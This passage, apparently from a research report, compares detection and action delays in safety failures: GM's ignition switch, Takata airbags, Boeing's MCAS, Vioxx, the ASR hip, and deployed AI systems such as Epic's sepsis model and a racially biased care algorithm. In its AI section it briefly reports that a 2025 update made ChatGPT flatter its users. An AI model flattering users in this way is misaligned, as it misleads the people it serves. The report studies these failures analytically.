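Valukas found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" and no deliberate cover-up. Lawyers for the Melton family rejected that conclusion, arguing in ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue, says plaintiff's lawyer* that GM's own documents prove it knew the switch was a safety problem.

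The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out evidence that GM's senior managers considered stalling a safety defect. It called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges. If the group is right, GM went against its own practice when it chose to class the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue. This would not prove that the engineers of 2004 and 2005 knew the airbags could fail, but a stall at speed is dangerous even when the airbags work.

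GM later admitted to concealing the defect, but only during the last part of the delay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* dates the company's failure to disclose the defect to NHTSA from spring 2012 to February 2014. In the September 2015 agreement that suspended the prosecution, GM also admitted misleading consumers and agreed to pay $900 million, according to the department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. Courthouse News reports that the silence lasted 20 months and that the first accidents linked to the switch occurred in 2005. By those dates, the admitted concealment covers about a fifth of the nine years before the recall, while misclassification and divided knowledge better explain the rest.

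NHTSA also had some of the crucial information more than six years before the recall. In 2007 a crash-research team working for the agency studied a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin and linked the ignition position to the airbags' failure to fire. Later that year NHTSA officials considered opening an investigation into Cobalt airbags but decided that the data did not show a trend.

### What Takata told carmakers

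Takata employees complained to one another for years about falsified test data. In February 2016 the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published some of their messages, along with Takata's replies.

The most detailed internal account is a memo of 6 January 2005 from Bob Schubert, an airbag engineer at Takata, to Al Bernat, a group vice-president. Schubert listed eight changes that colleagues had made to test reports on an inflator called the PSDI-5. They had altered some failing results to make them appear to meet the customer's specification, and had left others out. Carmakers began recalling the PSDI-5 in May 2015, more than ten years later. Takata maintains that the altered data had no direct connection with the ruptures.

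Takata responded similarly to other internal documents. In 2004 an engineering manager in Michigan wrote that colleagues were selectively modifying data for Asian customers, which Takata said it could not substantiate. In 2006 another manager described "cherry picked" reports, and Takata said the manager had no first-hand knowledge. A presentation from 2010, after the first recalls and deaths, compared true test results for an experimental inflator with the better results Takata's Japanese office had given Honda. Takata said this inflator never went into production.

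In February 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud for giving carmakers false test reports. It agreed to pay $850 million for the carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine. The plea is strong evidence that Takata concealed information from its customers, but it does not establish how much the fraud delayed discovery of the ageing fault. The standard tests would have missed the slow damage from moisture even if Takata had reported them honestly, though honest reports might have led Honda to distrust the inflators sooner.

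A dispute in March 2013 had a clearer effect on recalls. A carmaker wanted to know which cars to recall, and Takata asked one of its directors to present the answer. In private notes, he called the basis for limiting the recall a "blatant misrepresentation of the production records". He told a senior vice-president and the head of human resources, and refused to attend any meeting about the limits, so the company sent somebody else. In June 2014, 15 months later, Takata acknowledged that its records might be incomplete, and several carmakers widened their recalls.

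Takata never told NHTSA about the Swiss rupture through its normal reporting. Reuters' *Takata Failed to Report 2003 Air Bag Rupture to NHTSA* (2016) describes an internal report in which Takata blamed the rupture on too much propellant. In 2010, a US engineer asked whether the company should have disclosed it. Takata decided not to because the inflator was made outside the production period covered by its reply to NHTSA. But NHTSA was then examining whether Honda's recalls were wide enough, so a rupture outside that period was relevant. However, a rupture caused by overfilling would not have revealed the ageing fault.

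### How supplier and carmaker each held half the evidence

Honda received the accident reports, and Takata had the production records and the expertise to interpret a burst inflator. A U.S. House of Representatives timeline shows that they were slow to combine this information. The Alabama rupture happened in May 2004, but Takata did not receive photographs of the inflator until June 2005. Based on the photographs, Takata judged the rupture an anomaly and tested no inflators. Honda told Takata about three more ruptures between May and August 2007. Takata then tested about 128 inflators before it identified a manufacturing problem in September 2008.

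Honda could not check the limits of a recall without Takata's records, so the director's objection in 2013 mattered a great deal. NHTSA depended on both companies. In November 2014 Honda admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of death or injury, and the agency fined it $70 million. Those claims covered accidents of all kinds in Honda's cars, so the total does not reliably indicate how many ruptures NHTSA missed.

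Boeing and its supplier Collins Aerospace had a similar misunderstanding. The 737 MAX's alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had tested this software in July 2015 and missed the fault.

Boeing noticed the fault in the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack disagree alert in August 2017, complained to Collins and decided to postpone the correction until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, while Collins believed that Boeing had told them. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash that October, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

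Misclassification played a part here too, because Boeing did not regard the alert as essential to safety. The FAA's acting head agreed that the aircraft could meet safety rules without it, but said that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design. A working alert would have shown the Lion Air pilots that one sensor was probably wrong, but they would not have learned about MCAS from it.

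### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check, on its behalf, that designs comply with its rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified four occasions in the 737 MAX programme when these employees failed to protect the FAA's interests.

In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting's minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA accepted the plan. At least four of these representatives later knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee that investigated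 the 737 MAX found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

After a test flight in June 2016, another representative did raise concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation. Boeing's test pilots dismissed his concerns, and he did not take them to the FAA. When a different engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, the danger that the crews in both crashes faced.

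This is good evidence that delegation let Boeing's employees decide what to tell the FAA. They also had reasons to stay quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee accepts that withholding some of the information broke no FAA rule, and Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents about the slow response. The FAA also might not have acted if it had been told. Its offices communicated poorly about MCAS, and it let the aircraft keep flying after it understood the fault.

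### The messages about MCAS and the criminal case

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each 737 MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous model to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

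Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA on training. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, he asked the agency to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual. The officials who agreed learned about the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

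In November 2016 Forkner wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October, seven months after the second crash. Forkner's lawyers said he was complaining about a faulty simulator. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022, which weakens the messages as evidence of deliberate deception.

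The Justice Department charged Boeing itself in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and met conditions. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that Boeing agreed in return to pay $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November.

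Dozens of families asked an appeals court to revive the case, but it refused on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported on 26 May that the court had also declined to rehear it. The dismissal therefore stood, and Boeing had no conviction for deceiving the FAA.

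The families' lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the FAA's written warning after the Lion Air crash did not save the Ethiopian crew. The training would have had to prepare pilots much better than that warning did.

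### What Merck and DePuy left out

Merck told the FDA about three heart attacks among Vioxx patients that it left out of the published results of its VIGOR trial. At least two of the paper's authors knew of them in July 2000, and the FDA received the data in October. The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial that November, with 17 heart attacks among Vioxx patients and four among naproxen patients. The three missing cases would have raised the ratio from about four to one to five to one.

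Leaving three heart attacks out of the paper misled doctors more than the regulator. The journal's editors learned the full story through lawsuits and published an "expression of concern" in December 2005. Merck and the authors answered that the heart attacks came after a cut-off date the researchers had set in advance, and that including them would not change the conclusions. The editors objected that the paper had not disclosed that the trial counted stomach problems for longer than heart attacks. The three patients were also at low risk of heart disease, which weakened the paper's suggestion that the danger was mostly to high-risk patients.

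The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials are a stronger example of a regulator getting incomplete information. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had consulted for people suing Merck, described an internal company analysis from April 2001. It counted deaths among everyone who had joined the trials, including people who had stopped taking the drug. The death rate was about three times as high with Vioxx as with placebo (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

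Merck's report to the FDA in July 2001 counted only deaths during treatment or soon afterwards. It listed 29 deaths with Vioxx and 17 with placebo, a ratio of about 1.7. Merck said that it had kept the FDA informed and that the deaths had no common cause to suggest the drug was responsible. Counting only deaths near treatment is a legitimate method, but it can hide harm if patients stop taking a drug because it has made them ill. To judge the difference, the FDA also needed an analysis that included later deaths.

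DePuy's internal estimate of ASR hip failures has attracted more attention than its timing justifies, because the company made it in 2011, after the worldwide recall. Lawyers revealed the estimate at a trial in Los Angeles in January 2013. It projected that nearly 40% of the hips would fail within five years, about three times the rate in the British data that prompted the recall. DePuy said it had acted appropriately. Publishing the estimate would have helped patients who already had the implant but could not have brought the recall forward.

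In August 2009 the FDA told DePuy that its data did not show that the resurfacing version of its hip implant was safe and effective. The letter was confidential, so surgeons did not have this information. American surgeons went on implanting the total hip, which used the same cup, for another year.

### Did confidential settlements hide the faults?

From early 2006, GM's lawyers saw claims involving the switch and helped decide which cases to settle, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. GM reached a confidential settlement with the Melton family in September 2013, five months before the recall. Other families could not learn from that case what the expert had found.

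But litigation also exposed the fault in GM's ignition switches, which the company's own investigators had failed to compare. Lawsuits also produced the Merck and DePuy documents. Carmakers must report death claims to NHTSA even when they settle them, and the Center for Auto Safety wrote that GM's reports of such claims had revealed deaths and injuries linked to the switch as early as 2004.

GM's answers to the regulator may have contributed more to the delay than confidential settlements did. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the record of a July 2014 U.S. Senate hearing, GM told NHTSA in 2007 that it had not assessed the cause of one fatal crash, although a GM engineer had concluded a month earlier that the car had probably lost power. The evidence that settlements caused much of the delay is weaker, but a settlement that hid a fault would leave little evidence.

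### How many similar warnings came to nothing?

Investigators searched for documents about failures they already knew about. Valukas's team collected 41 million documents and the House committee about 600,000 pages, but neither published a count of the emails raising concerns about parts that never hurt anyone. Without that count, nobody can calculate how often a disaster follows a warning like Schubert's.

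The published documents give a rough idea of how often internal warnings proved right. Of the five Takata warnings that Senate staff selected, one concerned an inflator that the company never sold, and Takata disputed the substance or relevance of three others. Only a director's objection in 2013 clearly anticipated a mistake that the company later acknowledged. The staff chose these warnings because they looked damning, so the proportion of ordinary complaints that proved right is probably lower.

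Boeing also received serious warnings that had little to do with MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at its 737 factory, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He was worried about rushed production, not the MCAS design fault involved in the Lion Air crash four months later. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787, which has had no known lightning disaster. But a warning that seems to have come to nothing may still prove correct later. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Pierson's old factory had left out its bolts.

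GM's recalls after the scandal suggest that it had been tolerating many other faults. It issued more than 80 in 2014, covering about 30 million vehicles worldwide. But some of those faults might never have harmed anyone, and the company had probably become quicker to order a recall.

The warnings least affected by hindsight are those that revealed a departure from a standard already in force. GM's switch failed the company's own specification in 2002. Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, while FAA guidance assumed four. Schubert compared Takata's altered reports with the customer's requirements. People could see these discrepancies without knowing about any later death, although manufacturers also accept parts that miss a specification and hurt no one.

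## Which features of these failures lengthened the delay?

Recognising the cause took years for Vioxx, Takata's inflators, GM's ignition switch and probably the ASR hip, but only ten days for MCAS. The time from recognition to action varied just as widely, but the cases fall in a different order.

| Case | Latency | Detection lag | Reporting lag | Action lag | Dating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
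| Vioxx | Weeks | About 63 months | Under a month | 7 days | First heart attack soon after launch in May 1999; recognition with APPROVe in September 2004 |
| ASR resurfacing, Australia | Not recorded | Up to about 4 years | Not known; the registry told the regulator | 27 months | First use in 2003; registry finding in September 2007; withdrawal in December 2009 |
| Takata, ageing fault | 137 months | 42 months | 15 months, for doubts about recall limits | 0 to 12 months | Production from June 2000; Puerto Rico rupture reported in November 2011; national admission in May 2015 |
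| MCAS | 17 months | 10 days | At least 71 months, for the slow test pilot | 126 days | First false activation on 28 October 2018; FAA directive on 7 November |
| JPMorgan's model | 0 | At most 104 days | None for limit breaches | 0 to 6 weeks | Model in use from 27 January 2012; dropped on 10 May |
| GM ignition switch | Under a year | 93 months | About 20 months | 10 months | First known death in July 2005; switches compared by April 2013; recall in February 2014 |

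The GM row covers the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in late 2004, according to Washington Examiner's *Key events in GM’s ignition switch recall* (2014). The date of the first death comes from Legal Examiner's *NY Times Documents GM's Recalls Inaction and Trail of Fatal Crashes*, a law-firm site's summary of newspaper reporting. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* reports that GM learned of the switch comparison in April 2013.

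Dating recognition differently would move several cases from slow detection to slow action, or the reverse. The action lag would be 29 months for Vioxx if recognition were dated to the 2002 label, and two months for the ASR if it were dated to October 2009. If GM recognised the defect in spring 2012, when it has admitted its concealment began, its detection lag would fall to about 83 months and its action lag would double to 20 months.

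### Which features went with each kind of delay

In this table, long latency means more than five years from first use to first failure. "Payer held the evidence" means the company facing the cost controlled facts that outsiders needed to identify the cause.

| Case | High background rate | Long latency | Missing denominator | Innocent explanation | Payer held the evidence | Interim remedy judged sufficient |
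|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a new label |
| ASR | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, surgeon training |
| Takata | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, limited recalls |
| MCAS | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, a warning to pilots |
| JPMorgan | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bulletin to dealers |

A missing denominator has the clearest link with slow detection. Vioxx, Takata and GM all lacked one, and their detection lags were between 42 and 93 months. At GM, the part number stayed the same when the switch changed, which hid how many cars had the old one. Aerossurance explains that once investigators discovered the change, they realised the failures came from a smaller group of cars, so the risk in each was higher than they had thought.

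A high background rate made detection harder in the Vioxx and GM cases, since heart attacks and fatal crashes usually have other causes. But Takata's detection lag was 42 months even though its background rate was close to zero. Only Takata had a long latency, so these cases cannot show whether a long latency also usually slows detection.

The flaws in MCAS and JPMorgan's model may have been detected quickly because outsiders had to examine both failures, a feature missing from the table. The outsiders were crash investigators for MCAS and the bank's trading partners for the model.

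People who already knew about a fault were slow to act when they trusted an interim remedy. These remedies were surgeon training for the ASR, the warning to pilots for the 737 MAX and, if recognition came in 2002, the label for Vioxx. Takata's limited recalls delayed detection instead, because they were based on the wrong cause.

GM's ten-month action lag needs another explanation, because GM had issued its dealer bulletin in 2005, long before recognition. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* quotes Valukas's finding that the officials in charge set no timetables. In December 2013 GM's recall committee reviewed the proposal without seeing information about deaths, and the first recall came about six weeks later. According to Thompson (2014), the lead investigator had also missed fatality reports that might have exposed the same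 fault in the Saturn Ion. The first recall covered 619,122 cars, and GM added 748,024 twelve days later, according to WWNO (2014).

Independent evidence did not guarantee quick action either. Australia's registry had no stake in sales of the ASR implant, yet the ASR had one of the longest action lags.

### Could anyone have tested the innocent explanations?

All six cases had an explanation on which the product was sound, or sound enough to keep using.

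| Case | Explanation | Test that could have separated it from the true cause | Earliest practical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Naproxen had protected the comparison group | Pool the trials that compared Vioxx with placebo | June 2001, or April 2002 for a firmer result |
| ASR | Surgeons were positioning the cup badly | Compare it with other resurfacings, then check the total hip with the same cup | September 2007 and September 2008 |
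| Takata | A factory press or a bad batch was to blame | Fire old, well-made inflators from hot and cool places | About 2011 |
| MCAS | Pilots would treat it as a familiar fault | Put ordinary crews in a simulator with all the alerts | Before May 2017 |
| JPMorgan | The old model was too cautious | Run both models on the same positions and trace the difference | January 2012 |
| GM | A stalled car was a nuisance | Check whether the airbags work with the key in "accessory" | 2004 |

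Each explanation was partly true, and each supported a cheaper response than withdrawing the product. According to CBS News, GM engineers reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road. The argument about pilots differed slightly from the others, because those who made it accepted that MCAS could misfire and predicted that crews would cope.

Testing Vioxx meant waiting until enough heart attacks had occurred, and testing Takata's inflators meant waiting until they were old enough. At the 8.5% failure rate that Takata later found in Broward County, firing 35 inflators would have given a 95% chance of at least one rupture. At the 0.58% average for the most humid states, the same chance would have required firing about 515. Inflators available in 2011 were younger than those used to calculate these rates, so the number needed would probably have been higher.

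A simulator test of MCAS would have been much smaller. Suppose Boeing had tested 20 crews. If one crew in 100 fails, as the FAA assumed, the chance of two or more failures is under 2%. If one in ten fails, it is 61%, and if half fail, it is almost certain. Two or more failures would have been strong evidence against the assumption. However, crews in a simulator expect trouble and may do better than crews on an ordinary flight, so the test might have understated the failure rate.

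The outside study of the Wisconsin crash and a state trooper's report that reached the same conclusion were both public and in GM's files, but nobody at the company read either until 2013, according to Jalopnik.

Even a completed test may not settle the matter. The registry's comparison did not settle it for the ASR. Someone also has to decide in advance which result would make them give up the explanation.

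### How typical were these delays?

Larger studies give some idea of the usual delay, but they measure it between different events. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for prescription medicines withdrawn in at least one country. For each medicine, it found the earliest published report of the reaction that led to the withdrawal.

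The FDA approved 222 new drugs and biologics from 2001 to 2010, and Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all of them until February 2017. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and FDA safety communications, according to their abstract, which katheride reprinted in *Hot Topics*, a college library's research digest. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, also counts ordinary new warnings.

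*The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) uses dates from the chronologies that 27 carmakers submitted to NHTSA. For drugs and devices, Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* describes a study of 92 companies, which used dates supplied by FDA officials. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

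| Sample | Interval measured | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn medicines | First published report to first withdrawal | Median 6 years; 3 years for those launched after 1960 |
| 222 drugs approved 2001–2010, of which 71 had a safety event | Approval to first event | Median 4.2 years |
| 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020, of which 36 had a safety action | Approval to first action | Median 2.2 years |
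| 2,120 US vehicle recalls, 2009–2018 | Maker's stated awareness to recall | Mean 282 days |
| 4,271 medical product recalls, 2002–2013 | Maker's awareness to recall | About 80 days for severe defects at firms with all-male boards |
| 903 AI-enabled devices, of which 43 were recalled | Authorisation to recall | Median 458 days |

The 80-day figure comes from Friedman's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*. Friedman reports that firms with female directors recalled severely defective products 28 days (35%) sooner.

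The Vioxx delay was not especially long by these standards. Merck withdrew the drug 5.3 years after launch, while the median time to withdrawal for medicines launched after 1960 was ten years. Its heart warning came 35 months after approval, sooner than the median first safety event in Downing's study, though that study might not have counted a label change of this kind.

The ASR and GM delays look worse. Johnson & Johnson knew about the resurfacing device's high revision rate by September 2007 but took another 27 months to withdraw it, about ten times the 80-day figure. GM admitted staying silent for about 20 months, while the mean time from awareness to recall across 198 of its recalls was 160 days.

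Onakpoya's sample includes only medicines withdrawn by 2014, which makes withdrawals of recent medicines look faster than they are. A medicine launched in 2000, for example, could be included only if it was withdrawn within 14 years. Even with this bias, the interval from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently for medicines launched after 1960, although the first reports appeared sooner after launch.

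Vioxx also differed from most of the withdrawn medicines in the evidence behind its withdrawal. Case reports were the best evidence for 71% of the medicines, and only 7% had randomised trials or systematic reviews. Regulators may therefore mostly find harms that a doctor can recognise in one patient. A medicine that slightly raised the rate of a common disease might never be withdrawn, and so never appear in the sample.

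### What larger samples suggest about the features

Blaming users may slow withdrawal in general. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 medicines withdrawn over deaths. Withdrawal came an average of 13 years after the first reported death when the deaths followed overdoses, compared with four years when they occurred at normal doses. An overdose death, like a badly positioned hip cup, can be blamed on misuse. But only 12 medicines were in the overdose group, and some were sedatives that doctors may have been reluctant to lose.

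Astvansh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which device-company managers considered their understanding of the root cause when deciding whether to recall a product. An innocent explanation could delay a recall just by keeping the cause in dispute.

The company that would pay for a recall is usually the one that starts it. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counted 3,934 medical device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all started voluntarily by manufacturers. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 earlier device recalls at 50 companies. A chief executive's stake two percentage points larger was associated with a 26-day longer wait before a recall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*. This fits a financial motive for delay, although companies whose chief executives own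 more stock probably differ in other ways too.

Vehicle recalls affecting fewer than 100 cars took an average of 125 days, and those affecting more than 500,000 took an average of 571 days. Carmakers may be slower to make large recalls because they cost more, but delay may also make recalls larger, because the carmaker may go on building cars with the defect. Recalls involving a supplier were not consistently slower, so dividing knowledge between companies, as happened with Honda and Takata, may not cause long delays in most cases.

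The awareness dates come from the carmakers. Astvansh and colleagues checked them against 1.6 million complaints to NHTSA and found an earlier matching complaint for only 21 recalls. This check is reassuring about customers' complaints, but it could not detect an internal test or memo that a carmaker had left out.

### What six chosen failures cannot show

With only six cases, a pattern can appear by chance. If three of the six were picked at random to lack a denominator, all three would be among the four with long detection lags 20% of the time. Even a perfect match, with a feature present in all four slow cases and neither fast one, would occur one time in 15 if the feature were assigned to four cases at random. Deciding which features each case had also takes judgement, and the people deciding already know how long each delay lasted.

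The larger problem is that nobody knows how common innocent explanations are. If half of all faults have one, all six cases would have one by chance only about 2% of the time. If nine in ten do, this would happen more than half the time, and we would learn little from the explanations about why these failures took so long to catch.

Failures that were caught promptly would show how often the same features occur without a long delay. In June 2009 a brake disc failed on a car BMW staff were driving at one of its plants. BMW traced the fault to production tooling, used lot numbers to find the affected cars, and decided on a recall 16 days later. In April 2015 a supplier told GM about a steering-assembly error. GM concluded that the fault was confined to the cars the supplier had identified, and decided on a recall after 59 days. BMW and GM each blamed a limited manufacturing fault, much as Honda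 and Takata did in 2008, and apparently BMW and GM were right.

A small study could make this comparison. If 80% of slow recalls and 50% of prompt ones began with an innocent explanation that later proved wrong, a study would need about 36 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The vehicle data already include the text of all 2,120 chronologies, so researchers could match slow and prompt recalls by carmaker, year and type of part, then remove the dates before anyone coded the features. They would also need court records or internal documents for some of the recalls, because carmakers write the chronologies and may leave out explanations they later abandoned.

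## How long have failures of deployed AI systems gone unnoticed?

Among the cases with known dates, detection took between less than a day and almost six years. Staff at Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, knew by the next morning that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI noticed within a weekend that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. For at least 5.8 years before researchers published the evidence, a commercial algorithm had been underestimating how ill Black patients were.

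| System | Fault starts affecting people | Fault identified | Time between | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for allocating extra care | By 2013 | October 2019 | At least 5.8 years | Outside researchers with a hospital's data |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 2018 | June 2021 | 2.5 to 3.5 years | Researchers at a hospital system that used it |
| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | At most 30 days | Anthropic, after users complained |
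| Claude, faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | At most 10 days | Anthropic, after users complained |
| Claude, corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September 2025 | At most 8 days | Anthropic, after users complained |
| ChatGPT, flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | OpenAI, from early use and feedback |
| Cruise taxi, dragging a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | By the morning of 3 October 2023 | Less than a day | Cruise's staff |

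The two longest times end with a publication, so they include the months that researchers spent on analysis and peer review.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record software that more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

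*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

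The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, less than twice the rate among all patients. It also added little to what doctors were already doing. An alert could most plausibly have helped patients with sepsis who got antibiotics late, and only 183 of those patients had one.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was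 not the one that matters to patients. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

Later work supports Singh. Researchers at Michigan examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults and found that the model looked accurate if they counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan (2024)), when clinicians already suspected it. But Michigan's result does not hold for every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

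A shortage of data did not cause the delay. By a standard approximation, about 40 patients with sepsis are enough for an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.63 from one of 0.76. Michigan had eight such patients a day, so it could have collected 40 in less than a week and then waited for their diagnoses. The evidence-sufficient date for that hospital system was therefore probably within a month or so of the first scores, provided someone had chosen the clinical definition of sepsis beforehand. The study appeared 20 months after its last patient was admitted.

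Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. That fairly explains the original design, but doctors published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released the model.

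The new version was more accurate than the old one at all four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared them on 227,091 patient visits. The new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The study may somewhat overstate the new version's accuracy. Its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival without a blood count, up to 30% of cases at one site. Staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

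More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, 50 months after the Michigan study and 33 months after Epic released the replacement. For their patients, the action lag was already longer than the 27 months that the ASR hip stayed on sale in Australia. Nobody has shown how many patients this harmed, if any, because the studies measured the model's accuracy, not its effect on deaths.

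### The care-allocation algorithm

Many US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product with data from a large teaching hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and included the software's scores and each patient's diagnoses, test results and costs.

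The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Cost looked like a good substitute for health by some measures of accuracy, so a developer who checked predicted costs against actual costs could easily have been satisfied. Finding the bias required comparing the predictions with patients' health separately for each race.

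The fault was in the design, so it was present from the start. The hospital had the data to reveal it by the end of 2015, nearly four years before the paper appeared in October 2019. Few outsiders could have done the analysis, because companies rarely release the inputs and scores of commercial algorithms.

The next day, 25 October, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth, the parent company of the algorithm's maker, Optum, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the departments wanted Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. By then Optum had repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers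 on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% in testing. This is good evidence that Optum could have fixed the fault years earlier, though it does not show how soon hospitals received the new version.

Drift can also cause slow failures. The US veterans' health service uses an algorithm to identify patients at high risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, found that the share of the algorithm's high-risk predictions that proved correct had fallen. With more than five million observations a year, even a small decline would have been measurable long before the study.

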